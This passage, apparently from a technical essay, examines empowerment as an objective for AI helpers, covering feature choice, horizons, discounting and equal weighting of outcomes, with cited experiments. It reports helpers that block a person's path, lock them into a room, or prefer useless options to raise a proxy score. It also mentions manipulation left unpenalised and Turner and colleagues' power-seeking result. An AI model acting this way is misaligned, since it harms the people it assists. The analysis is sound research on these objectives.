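which is the person's influence over the details that the merging erased. Details that nobody influences cost nothing to drop and earn nothing if kept. A state that recorded every falling leaf would still give the garden 4 bits.

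So a coarser description can only lower a plan's score or leave it unchanged. But the inequality doesn't determine which of two plans scores higher. Suppose two plans have no outcomes in common, like the garden and the library, and each offers at least two. The designer can make either plan win by merging all of the other plan's outcomes into one. For example, merging all the library's outcomes into "in the library" lowers its score to 0, so the garden wins.

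One kind of comparison holds whichever features the designer chooses. In a deterministic world, if everything the person can reach under one plan is also within reach under another, the second plan scores at least as high, however the designer merges outcomes. But if each plan offers at least two outcomes, including one that the other lacks, the designer can make either plan score higher by choosing which outcomes to merge. A helper that opens one door without closing another therefore never lowers the score, while a helper with time to open only one of two doors needs somebody's view about which differences matter.

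A helper could cut an apple into eighths for the person sitting in front of it. If the person has a knife and can use it, they can already produce any arrangement of pieces, so cutting the apple for them only takes away the whole one. Leaving it alone then scores at least as high under every representation. If the person's hands are too weak to cut it, the helper's cutting gives them pieces to pick up but removes the choice of a whole apple, so each plan offers something the other lacks.

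| What the state records | Apple left whole | Apple in eighths |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which pieces the person has taken | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| How many eighths the person has taken | 1 bit | 3.17 bits |
| Whether the person has taken any apple | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the person has a whole apple | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The person can take any of $2^8 = 256$ combinations of the eight separate pieces, which gives the 8 bits. A hungry person might accept the second row, although few would care which eighth they get. The last row is necessary for someone who wants to paint a still life.

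### Variance as a substitute for counting

This problem is easy to miss in grid worlds because the grid already comes with a list of separate outcomes. Lunar Lander has no such list. The bonus that Du and colleagues used there is the variance of the lander's final position, which leaves out velocity, tilt, angular velocity and contact with the ground, although these are also part of the game's state. A lander that hangs still above the landing site therefore counts as the same outcome as one that passes through the same point while spinning.

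Variance measures how far apart outcomes are, not which ones count as different, so it can rank situations differently from empowerment. In a straight 10-metre corridor, someone who can stop only at the two ends, with equal probability, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25 square metres. Someone who can stop at any of 11 marks spaced a metre apart has $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits, but if they are equally likely to stop at each, the variance is only 10 square metres. A helper that maximised variance would therefore prefer the corridor where the person can stop only at the ends.

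Renaming states doesn't change mutual information, but changing units changes variance. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000. That wouldn't matter in Lunar Lander, because Du and colleagues tuned the weight on the bonus, trying values from 0.00001 to 10 before settling on 0.001. Such tuning compensates for a change of units only if the change scales every coordinate equally. Suppose one control lets a pilot end up 2 metres to the left or right, and another lets the pilot tilt the craft 30 degrees either way. Both give 1 bit of mutual information. In metres and radians the variances are 4 and 0.27, so the first control scores higher, but in metres and degrees they are 4 and 900, so the second scores higher. Du and colleagues avoided this comparison by using only positions. A designer who wanted to include tilt would have to decide how many degrees of tilt should count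 the same as a metre of position.

Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Du and colleagues' paper, raised similar concerns. One asked for details of how the formulation of the state space affects the variance measure, and thought that calling the method an application of empowerment was a strong claim. After reading the reply, the reviewer still found it unclear how the approach would scale to more complex state spaces, but supported acceptance if the claims were suitably modest.

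Another reviewer asked what a wheelchair would do if it tried to empower its occupant in this way. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always ends with the occupant on the other side of the road. Jaywalking has more varied outcomes, so the measure may favour it. Most of those extra outcomes depend on the drivers and not on the occupant, so true empowerment would not count them. The reviewer posed this as a question about a limitation, and later wrote that the reply had mostly answered the questions in the review.

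Du and colleagues also compared a helper that counted states with one that used variance in their grid of heavy blocks. With a simulated person trapped in a corner, the helper that counted states got the person to the goal in all 100 trials, in 5.24 steps on average. The helper that used variance succeeded in 99 per cent of trials and averaged 8.79 steps. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to variance being a less accurate measure, which occasionally led the helper to block the goal.

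The gap widened in harder tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the variance-based helper did worse than a randomly acting one once the grid held more blocks. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it scored 5.13, compared with 69.26 for random action and 91.33 for ESR, which learns its own description of the state. These results show that a helper using a crude measure of empowerment can do worse than one acting at random. They do not isolate the effect of the representation, because ESR also looks further ahead and uses the person's actual behaviour.

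### Using the person's own senses

In the original theory, the outcome is whatever reaches the organism's sensors, so two states count as different only if the organism can tell them apart. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe their measure as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism".

The choice of sensors affects empowerment even in a toy world. Salge and colleagues mapped five-step empowerment in a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but its sensors do not register where the box is, every cell scores the same. If the sensors do register the box, cells close to it score higher, because from there the agent can make a change that its sensors will register. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states the general rule that only information that is both actionable and perceivable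 contributes to empowerment. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the empowerment of an agent with only location sensors measures its influence over its future location.

An animal's sensors aren't arbitrary. The 2014 paper describes how, once each sensor carries a penalty, some sensors reliably disappear while others provide enough empowerment to outweigh it. Evolution would then have fitted the animal's senses to what it can usefully do. This is a good reason to prefer the animal's own list of differences to an engineer's, at least in the surroundings where the animal evolved.

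A helper has no access to the person's senses, so it must model them. Eyesight and hearing are the easy parts to model, but what a person can distinguish also depends on knowledge and experience. If a person cannot read the language of eight books, the books count as eight outcomes when judged by their covers, but arguably as one when judged by their contents. Two wines may taste the same to a beginner, who may learn to tell them apart within a year. The designer therefore needs a model of human perception, attention and knowledge, in addition to the model of human action.

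Existing systems mostly skip this step. ESR, for example, uses the same description of the state for the helper and the person and doesn't model the person's observations separately. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this as a limitation and warns of problems if a helper can restrict what it observes.

Even a perfect model of a person's senses would leave out some things that people care about. Someone whose pension fund is emptied today may not notice for twenty years, and a donor who pays for a village well may never see it. A measure that counts only what the person will perceive within the horizon leaves out influence over such outcomes. Adding them would be sensible, but somebody has to decide which unperceived outcomes to add.

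### Learning the features from data

Another reply is that nobody needs to write the list, because a neural network can learn it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) gives the best theoretical support for this. The agent in the paper has many numbered ways of behaving, called skills. It picks one and acts, and a second network predicts the skill from the starting state and a later state. The agent gets a reward when the prediction is right, so it learns skills with recognisably different results. The second network needs only the state features that help it predict the skill.

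The researchers divide the state into three groups of features: those the agent can influence, those it cannot influence but that affect the first group, and the rest. A locked gate that opens at random would be in the second group, and the colour of the sky usually in the third. If the networks keep no more information than they need, and the features in the third group can eventually take any of their values, the learned description does not depend on those features. In tests on a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and images of a kitchen, they added dimensions of random noise to the state. The learned description varied at least roughly a thousand times more with the real features than with the noise.

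This spares designers from having to guess which features are irrelevant. It helps less in the garden and library examples, because irrelevant noise doesn't change an exact empowerment score anyway, and the disputed features, such as books and flowers, are all ones the person can control. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the learned description misses relevant features in some environments. They also show that it keeps all of them if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and any two outcomes can be reached from some shared starting point in a fixed number of steps. Under those conditions, the description would record which book the reader is holding and also which page corners the reader has folded.

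The method sorts features by the agent's control over them and has no information about their importance. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when being able to choose among its skills is worth nothing. For any number of distinguishable outcomes, they construct a case in which the agent controls which outcome occurs, but the rewards it might later face differ only in ways that its skills cannot affect.

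A learned empowerment score also depends on the data it was learned from. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimated empowerment from recorded behaviour alone. This is roughly the position of a helper that has records of what people do but can't make them try everything. In one task, a simulated robot can kick a ball, dribble it or walk away, so empowerment should be high near the ball. But in one dataset, nearly all the recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling. Training used a weight to keep the learned behaviour close to the recordings. When this weight was 0.001, estimated empowerment peaked around the ball, but when it was 0.01, the estimate dipped exactly where the ball was.

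A helper for people could make the same mistake. If nobody in the records ever took a wheelchair into the garden, a cautious estimator may rate the garden as offering nothing to do. Broader data reduce the risk. Garg and colleagues found that a much wider range of weights worked well on a dataset with more varied behaviour near the ball.

The researchers could tell the good map from the bad one because they already knew what the map should look like. Computing the true value is intractable in continuous environments, so they checked their estimates in places whose structure makes the answer obvious, such as a maze with junctions and dead ends. Anyone checking a map of a person's home or working life needs a view about where that person's important choices lie.

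### Recording everything

A designer could try to avoid choosing by using the most detailed physical description available. Merging states can only lose information, so the finest description loses the least. It also counts differences that no one cares about. Ji and colleagues make this precise with $K$ outcomes that all lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of one point. If each skill leads reliably to a different outcome, the empowerment is

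$$\gamma \log_2 K \text{ bits},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose also that the value of an outcome changes smoothly, so that moving the outcome by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $d$. Then no two skills can differ in value by more than $2\gamma\epsilon$. With a million resting places for a teacup inside a circle 1 millimetre in radius, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the person has 19.7 bits of control over where the cup stands. The choice is worth at most 0.002 on a scale where moving the cup a metre could be worth 1. With a continuous range of resting places, the score is infinite.

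The usual remedy is to fix a resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that heat and imperfect sensors limit the resolution of any physical system, and suggests either rounding outcomes to a chosen size $\epsilon$ or assuming an explicit amount of noise. Either step makes the score finite, but the chosen size can decide the ranking. For example, a person who can walk to any point along a 100-metre corridor has more distinct outcomes than one who can place a coin anywhere on a square tray 10 centimetres wide if $\epsilon$ is 1 centimetre, but fewer if it is 0.01 millimetres.

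| Resolution | Corridor | Tray |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 9.97 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 mm | 16.6 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 0.1 mm | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 0.01 mm | 23.3 bits | 26.6 bits |

The tray's count catches up with the corridor's because the tray has two dimensions and the corridor has one. Making the resolution ten times finer multiplies the corridor's count by ten and the tray's by a hundred. At a fine enough resolution, the plan with more independently controllable dimensions always has the higher count, however small the range of each dimension.

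In practice the choice may matter less than the table suggests. Garg and colleagues faced a version of the problem, because without noise their score reaches its maximum whenever the skills follow separate paths, however close together. They therefore added noise to the agent's actions. Varying the amount from 0.0001 to 0.1 in one maze barely changed the final estimate. That is reassuring about mazes, where walls make the main differences between outcomes large. Their estimator also represents each skill's future as a bell-shaped distribution in a learned space, which may blur nearby outcomes regardless of how much noise they add.

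The least arbitrary resolution is probably the precision with which the person can move. Nobody can place a coin by hand to within a hundredth of a millimetre, so the tray would not give more bits than the corridor. But the designer would then have to measure how steady the person's hand is, and the same tray would give a watchmaker more bits than it would give someone with a tremor.

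## How far ahead should the helper look?

Even with a settled list of features, the number of outcomes a person can reach depends on how much time they have. The designer therefore also has to choose a horizon, which is how far ahead the helper looks.

### A number of steps or a random moment

The original measure fixes a number of steps, $T$, and depends only on the state in which each sequence of $T$ actions ends. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* points out that each sequence can then be treated as one large action, which keeps the mathematics simple. The computation still grows quickly with $T$. Five possible actions give 125 sequences of three steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten.

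ESR draws the future moment at random instead. After each step the draw stops with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and otherwise moves on, so the chance of landing exactly $k$ steps ahead is

$$P(K = k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}.$$

The helper looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the average is 10 steps, but more than half of the draws are 7 steps or fewer and about one in eight is more than 20. A fixed horizon of $T$ steps ignores everything after step $T$, while a discount factor gives later steps less and less weight, but never zero.

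Suppose a helper can take someone through one of two gates. Gate A opens onto a courtyard with four rooms, each a dead end one step away. Gate B opens onto a path that forks in two at every step, and the branches never rejoin. In $T$ steps, the person can reach 4 distinguishable ends through gate A, however large $T$ is, and $2^T$ through gate B.

| Steps ahead ($T$) | Gate A | Gate B | The helper picks |
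|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | A |
| 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | either |
| 3 | 2 bits | 3 bits | B |
| 10 | 2 bits | 10 bits | B |

A discount factor produces the same switch. ESR adds up the influence of each action, weighted by $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ If the person takes every branch equally often, gate A gives 2 bits for the choice of room and nothing afterwards, while gate B gives 1 bit at every fork, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ bits. The helper therefore picks A if $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and B if it is above.

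In this formula, $\gamma$ sets both how far ahead the helper looks in each measurement and how much weight it gives now to the scores it will record later. These can be called look-ahead and patience, and other researchers set them separately. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) used a look-ahead of three steps in every experiment, then added up the scores over a whole episode with a discount. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested a patience of zero in the grid of blocks, so that the helper always took the most empowering action of the moment, and the helper did far worse than with 0.9.

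The amount of time a step covers also varies between systems. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Jung, Polani and Stone note that a simulation with very small steps may need a prohibitive amount of computation, because it takes many more steps to cover the same period. Short look-ahead was enough for the scenarios they tested, but a designer who copies "three steps" from one system to another may be changing how far ahead in time the helper looks.

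### Too short and too long

A helper that looks only a few steps ahead misses whatever lies beyond them. Salge and colleagues observe that an agent in a locked room, with the walls one step away, generally has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. A helper that looks one step ahead therefore sees no benefit in unlocking the door.

At the other extreme, a long horizon can give every state the same score. In their maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can get from any square to any other, so every square scores $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. The same happens in any deterministic world where everything can be undone, once the horizon is long enough to undo it. A helper with such a horizon scores leaving a wheelchair by the bed the same as leaving it at the far end of the house, provided the person can eventually get to it.

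Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found a mostly flat map at 32 steps in a gridworld of their own. Their remedy, designed for training an agent before it has a task, is to add up the empowerment $\mathfrak{E}_k$ for every number of steps $k$, with a weight that shrinks as $k$ grows:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda = \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \mathfrak{E}_k.$$

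They say this removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment. It does keep the map from going flat, because the short horizons still count, but the choice between the gates now depends on $\lambda$. Over a long episode, gate A scores $2/(1-\lambda)$ and gate B scores $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, so the helper again switches from A to B at 0.5.

With a random future moment, a long horizon causes a different problem, in which the influence of any single action fades. A proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relies on this. If every state stays reachable, then as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the distribution of the future state no longer depends on the present state or action. (The paper's theorem linking its score to reward needs a $\gamma$ close to 1.)

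The effect is large even in a tiny world. Suppose someone tosses a coin at every step to decide between the kitchen and the bedroom. Each choice settles where they are one step later, and then the next choice overrides it. The randomly drawn future room matches today's choice with probability $1-\gamma/2$, which gives these scores:

| $\gamma$ | Average look-ahead | One choice | All choices, discounted | If the first choice is permanent |
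|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.19 bits | 0.38 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.007 bits | 0.07 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00007 bits | 0.007 bits | 1 bit |

The last column describes a helper that locks the person into whichever room they enter first. Locking the door raises the score, because the choice then lasts. If the state includes a clock, locking the door and leaving it open both score exactly 1 bit, so the helper has no incentive to do either.

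Capacity over a long fixed horizon has the opposite bias when some steps are irreversible. Suppose a household has $N$ reversible arrangements and $m$ independent things that can each happen only once, such as posting a letter or eating the last slice of cake. Before any of those things has happened, the person can eventually reach $N \times 2^m$ states, which gives a capacity of $\log_2 N + m$ bits. Eating the cake removes 1 bit, and no reversible step can restore it because all $N$ arrangements are already counted. A helper with a long enough horizon will therefore guard against every irreversible step, and will give eating the cake the same weight as selling a house that nobody can buy back.

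### A helper in the way

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) tested look-ahead and patience together in a small grid. One simulated agent, the leader, represents the person and wants an apple. The helper never learns about the apple. It tries to increase the leader's choice, measured either as the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps or as the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps.

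They built two scenes. In one, a door separates the leader from the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end hallway, so the leader needs no help but the helper could get in the way. They trained the leader first, alongside a helper that acted randomly, then froze the leader's behaviour and trained the helper. The helper looked ahead 1, 3 or 12 steps, with 12 being effectively unlimited in a grid of that size, and its discount factor was 0.1 or 0.7. Each setup produced the same outcome in all 10 runs, whichever measure they used.

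With the higher discount factor, helpers with longer look-ahead opened the door in one scene, and in the other they moved to a far-away cell and left the hallway clear. With the same discount factor but short look-ahead, the helper stood at the hallway entrance and kept the leader from the apple.

The harmful blocking came from combining patience with a short look-ahead. One step ahead, a leader in an open cell has five possible outcomes (four moves and staying put), a leader in a corridor has three, and a leader at the blind end has two. A patient helper learns that the leader is heading for these low-scoring cells and blocks it. The calculation also assumes that the helper stays where it is for the next $n$ steps. With a look-ahead of 12, a helper standing in the entrance therefore counts as a wall between the leader and the hallway, so it scores better by standing somewhere else.

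Looking further ahead is not always safer, though. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method with look-aheads from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and left the hallway clear only at 1 and 2, so only a look-ahead of 2 worked in both scenes. The original code uses 10, which failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximation mixes the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

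These are two hand-built scenes with yes-or-no results. The horizon mattered less in the paper's other tests. In one, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two kinds. The consumers' attempts to consume failed 33.6 per cent of the time when the helper handed out resources at random, 8.1 per cent when it was trained on their actual rewards, and 7.9 per cent when it used the entropy measure, whether it looked one step ahead or three. In a foraging game, a helper that looked one step ahead did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. Short look-ahead seems to do harm mainly where a person has to pass through a narrow place to get what they want.

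Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend choosing an appropriate look-ahead and discount factor, and they could tell which settings were appropriate because they knew where the apple was. A designer who tunes the horizon this way uses a goal, even if the finished helper has no belief about goals.

### Trading the present against the future

The helper's choice between the two gates changes with $T$, even though the person and the paths stay the same. Someone with a few minutes before a train has good reason to prefer the courtyard, while someone with a free afternoon may prefer the path. Setting $T = 1$ or $T = 3$ for both of them means judging how much their later options matter compared with their immediate ones.

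As with the choice of features, no such judgment is needed when one plan leaves open every option that another does. The horizon determines which plan is better when one gives the person more options now and the other gives more later.

One could reply that a discount factor can represent a fact. The random draw continues with probability $\gamma$ at each step, so $\gamma$ could be the person's chance of surviving that step. If the risk of death is constant, a life expectancy of 40 years gives $\gamma = 0.975$ per year, and one of 4 years gives 0.75. Options ten years away would then be weighted 0.78 and 0.06 respectively. This is a sensible way to handle mortality, but it leaves open how much a later option should count if the person does live to use it.

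In an online exchange with Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Stephen Zhao, who had considered researching human empowerment, argued that a "reasonable" cutoff is hard to define. A helper with too short a cutoff is myopic, and one with too long a cutoff has you hoard money and never spend it. Any fixed number of years creates odd cases around the cutoff, and Zhao doubted that a cutoff that adapts to the situation would be easy to build.

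Cannell agreed that a helper devoted purely to long-term empowerment would always favour saving over spending, but thought the problem smaller than it looks because much apparent spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends improves social standing, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. In Du and colleagues' tests, a lander hovered without landing, which Cannell blamed on the game being short. Some purchases, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, still need explaining, and Cannell had two proposals for them. The designer could tune the helper's discount rate to match the human one, or use learned human values for the short term and keep empowerment for the long term. Cannell expected short-term values to be much easier to learn, and warned that too much discounting would undermine the argument that empowerment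 and people's values converge in the long run.

Both proposals are reasonable, but both bring back some of the value learning that empowerment was supposed to replace. A helper that uses learned values for the short term still has to infer people's goals up to the horizon. Matching the human discount rate requires estimating how people weigh the present against the future, which is part of what they value. Cannell's point about conversion also depends on the state representation, because the helper credits the evening with friends only if its list of features includes friendships.

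Another participant asked how the formula would distinguish two cases. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, after which the person is better at acquiring resources for the rest of their life. Cannell replied that a very capable AI would do better to create the wealth directly. That makes manipulation inefficient, but the long-horizon score does not penalize it.

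### One discount for the person and one for the helper

Heitzig and Potham split the choice into two discounts and call both normative parameters. The person's discount, $\gamma_h$, sets how much less a goal counts the further away it is, so a goal that the person is certain to reach in $d$ steps has a capability of $\gamma_h^d$. The helper's discount, $\gamma_r$, sets how much the person's later power counts relative to their power now.

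They set $\gamma_h$ below 1 because a goal may become irrelevant while the person is still working towards it, which is at least partly a matter of fact. To justify setting $\gamma_r$ below 1, they adopt an axiom called impatience, under which moving power to an earlier moment is always an improvement. Someone who thinks a person's freedom matters just as much at 60 as at 30 would reject the axiom.

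The person's discount, $\gamma_h$, affects how many times the helper asks for confirmation before obeying. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a person who sometimes gives the wrong order, the helper asks once because $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. By the same formula, it would obey at once at 0.9, ask twice at 0.999, and ask three times at 0.9999. They set the helper's own discount to zero here, so all of the extra caution comes from the assumption that the person doesn't mind waiting.

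The helper's discount matters when the person's power changes over time. Suppose a course of physiotherapy would leave someone with 1 bit of power this year and 3 bits next year, while skipping it would leave them with 2 bits this year and 1 bit next year. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power, with their two parameters for aversion to inequality between people and between moments both set to 1, the better plan has the smaller total:

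$$\text{therapy: } 2^{-1} + \gamma_r 2^{-3}, \qquad \text{no therapy: } 2^{-2} + \gamma_r 2^{-1}.$$

The helper favours the therapy only if $\gamma_r$ exceeds $2/3$. Its choice also depends on the parameter for inequality between moments, because a strong aversion to lean years counts against the therapy.

The split lets a designer build a helper that respects someone's hurry today and still protects their options for next year, which a single $\gamma$ can't do. The split also means the designer has to justify two numbers instead of one.

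### Reading patience from behaviour

The discount is hard to measure from behaviour, though measuring it would be more convenient than choosing it. Someone who takes \$100 today over \$120 in a year may have a yearly discount factor below 0.83, but they may also have rent due this week or doubt that the \$120 will ever arrive. The same choice fits many combinations of patience, needs and beliefs. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose.

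Experiments can narrow this down by making the payment certain and repeating the question with different sums and dates. That gives a fair estimate of how people choose, but leaves open whether the helper should copy those choices. Many people discount the near future more steeply than they think wise. A helper that uses the discount rate implied by someone's spending will help them empty their savings account, while one that uses the rate they would endorse on reflection will sometimes work against what they are doing. To choose between these rates, the designer has to decide which of the person's choices are mistakes.

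Estimating a discount for one person is therefore value learning, though not goal inference in the strict sense, because a helper can know how patient someone is without knowing whether they want tea. It is also a much smaller task than learning a whole reward function. A designer could offer people pairs of options like the two gates and check whether a single $\gamma$ predicts their choices. But if people are patient about their pensions and impatient about their coffee, the helper needs a separate discount for each kind of outcome, and the designer then has to specify much of a reward function.

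## Does giving every outcome equal weight amount to assuming a goal?

Once a designer has chosen the list of outcomes and the horizon, a helper that counts outcomes gives each one the same weight. It makes the same choices as a helper that assumes the person is equally likely to want each outcome. That assumption can be wrong, even though counting appears to leave values out by ranking no outcome above another.

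### Eight outcomes against two

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the person wants exactly one of them. The helper can offer option X, which lets the person reach any of eight outcomes, or option Y, which lets them reach the other two. Every action has a definite result, and the person always picks the right action for their goal. The helper counts reachable outcomes, scoring X at $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and Y at $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, so it offers X.

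A second helper tries to maximise the chance that the person gets what they want. If $p(g)$ is the probability that the person wants outcome $g$, and $A$ is the set of outcomes that an option puts within reach, that chance is

$$P(\text{success} \mid A) = \sum_{g \in A} p(g).$$

With $M$ equally likely goals, the sum is $|A|/M$, so

$$\log_2 |A| = \log_2 M + \log_2 P(\text{success} \mid A).$$

The term $\log_2 M$ is the same for every option, so the two helpers rank the options in the same order. Under equal weights, X succeeds 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent. If people instead want one of Y's two outcomes 90 per cent of the time, X succeeds 10 per cent of the time and Y 90 per cent. But the count is still 3 bits for X and 1 for Y, so the first helper still offers X.

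The two helpers can disagree when a helper's action is a gamble. Suppose one option gives the person four outcomes for certain, and another gives them either one or eight with equal probability. Under equal weights, the first option has a 40 per cent chance of success and an average of 2 bits, while the second has a 45 per cent chance and an average of 1.5 bits. A helper that averages bits is therefore more averse to risk than one that averages success, but it still treats all outcomes as equally important.

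*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) derives the same kind of identity for the goal-conditioned measure of individual power, with a uniform prior over goals. It also describes the robot's score as one that "carries no prior", because the robot knows the list of goals but has no belief about which one the person holds. Both descriptions are accurate. The helper is goal-agnostic because it has no beliefs about the person. But a designer who knew the 90 per cent figure and installed the counting helper anyway would be giving most people the wrong option, and the helper's lack of beliefs would not be a good excuse for that choice.

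### Equal weights as an axiom

Heitzig and Potham adopt equal weighting openly, as an axiom they call neutrality. A person's power may depend on how their chances of success are spread across the list of goals, but not on which goal has which chance. Swapping someone's chance of finding food with their chance of finding a particular hat would leave their power unchanged. Without the axiom, each goal could have its own weight $w_g$:

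$$I_w(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w_g\, C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

A designer who wants to be neutral gives every outcome equal weight, to avoid deciding for other people that food matters more than hats. That motive is respectable, but equal weights are still one choice among many, and few people would say that food and hats matter equally to them.

An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), makes the link to a prior easy to see. It rewrites the sum as the number of goals times an average over goals, so that a program can estimate the sum by sampling. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the average is the probability that someone with a randomly drawn goal would achieve it twice in a row.

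Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior that the robot updates as it learns about people's goals. Adjusting the speed of learning would give a range of helpers between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. In this range, the goal-agnostic helper starts with equal weights and never updates them.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the list divides up goals, because a goal listed in twenty variations counts twenty times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and offer an alternative that makes each individual state a goal. In 2025 they had rejected single-state goals, partly because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements".

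### When actions have uncertain results

Proposition 3 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper relates channel capacity to equal weights in noisy worlds. The person makes a single choice and always takes the best action for their goal. Each of the $k$ outcomes is a goal, and $\zeta$ is 1. Individual power is then

$$I = \log_2 Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} \max_a P(s' \mid a),$$

and the proposition states that capacity $\mathfrak{E}$ is at most $I$. For larger values of $\zeta$, individual power is at least as large as a version of capacity with a penalty for unpredictable results.

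The proof for $\zeta = 1$ compares each action's outcome distribution with a reference distribution, $q(s') = \max_a P(s' \mid a)/Z$. No action gives $s'$ a higher probability than this maximum, so $P(s' \mid a)/q(s')$ is at most $Z$. The divergence of each action's outcome distribution from $q$ is therefore at most $\log_2 Z$. Mutual information can't exceed the average of these divergences, so capacity can't exceed $\log_2 Z$.

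Since $Z/k$ is the chance of success for someone whose goal is equally likely to be any of the $k$ outcomes, the proposition amounts to a guarantee:

$$P(\text{success under equal weights}) \ge \frac{2^{\mathfrak{E}}}{k}.$$

The three unpredictable buses from earlier had a capacity of 0.7 bits, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 54 per cent. The actual rate is 60 per cent. If every action has a definite result, the actual rate equals the guaranteed minimum, and the guarantee becomes the counting rule.

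In noisy worlds, a higher guarantee doesn't always mean a higher success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states in which a person chooses among 8 actions with 5 possible outcomes. Ranking the states by capacity and ranking them by individual power put about 79 per cent of pairs in the same order (a mean Kendall correlation of 0.58). Noise therefore weakens the match between capacity and a uniform prior, but it doesn't bring the capacity ranking closer to what people want.

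In those simulations, every outcome was also a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that maximising capacity can lead a helper to choose an option that is useless for every goal. In their example, a person wants one of four things and has three steps. The helper can either make the controls for those four things work or connect the person to a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. The board allows $8^3 = 512$ different histories, or 9 bits. The useful controls allow 13, or 3.7 bits, because the person can get one of four things at one of three times, or none at all. A helper that maximises capacity picks the board, which leaves all four goals out of reach. This in effect gives every history equal weight, so nearly all the weight falls on patterns of switches.

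### Power as average value

A uniform prior over single outcomes is a crude picture of what people want, since most people would accept a second choice. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a more general definition. They were asking whether AI agents would seek power for themselves, but the definition works for anyone. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward that anyone could collect from state $s$ if the reward function were $R$. Power is the average of this quantity over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments:

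$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the person moves to an outcome in one step and stays there. With $N$ outcomes available, their power is the expected value of the best one, which is $N/(N+1)$. This gives $8/9 \approx 0.89$ for X and $2/3 \approx 0.67$ for Y. X still ranks higher, but the gap is much smaller than 80 per cent against 20, because someone who can't have their favourite outcome still gets the better of Y's two. So even a designer who is sure all outcomes deserve equal treatment needs a view about how much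 people mind getting their second choice, at least when providing extra options means giving up something else.

The result depends on $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution rewarding only a dead end gives the dead end the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, they take any $\mathcal{D}$ and form every version of it that reassigns the rewards among the states. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, at least as many versions give the first state more power as give the second more power.

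A result can hold for most possible distributions of what people want and still fail for the actual one, as the ten outcomes show. Suppose people want each of Y's two outcomes 45 per cent of the time and each of X's eight outcomes 1.25 per cent of the time. This distribution has 45 versions, one for each choice of the two popular outcomes. X does better in 44 of them, and Y does better only in the actual one, where both popular outcomes are Y's. Counting versions this way gives each one equal weight, which replaces a uniform prior over outcomes with a uniform prior over priors. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" also weights every version equally, although some may be likelier in practice.

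### A theorem about average reward

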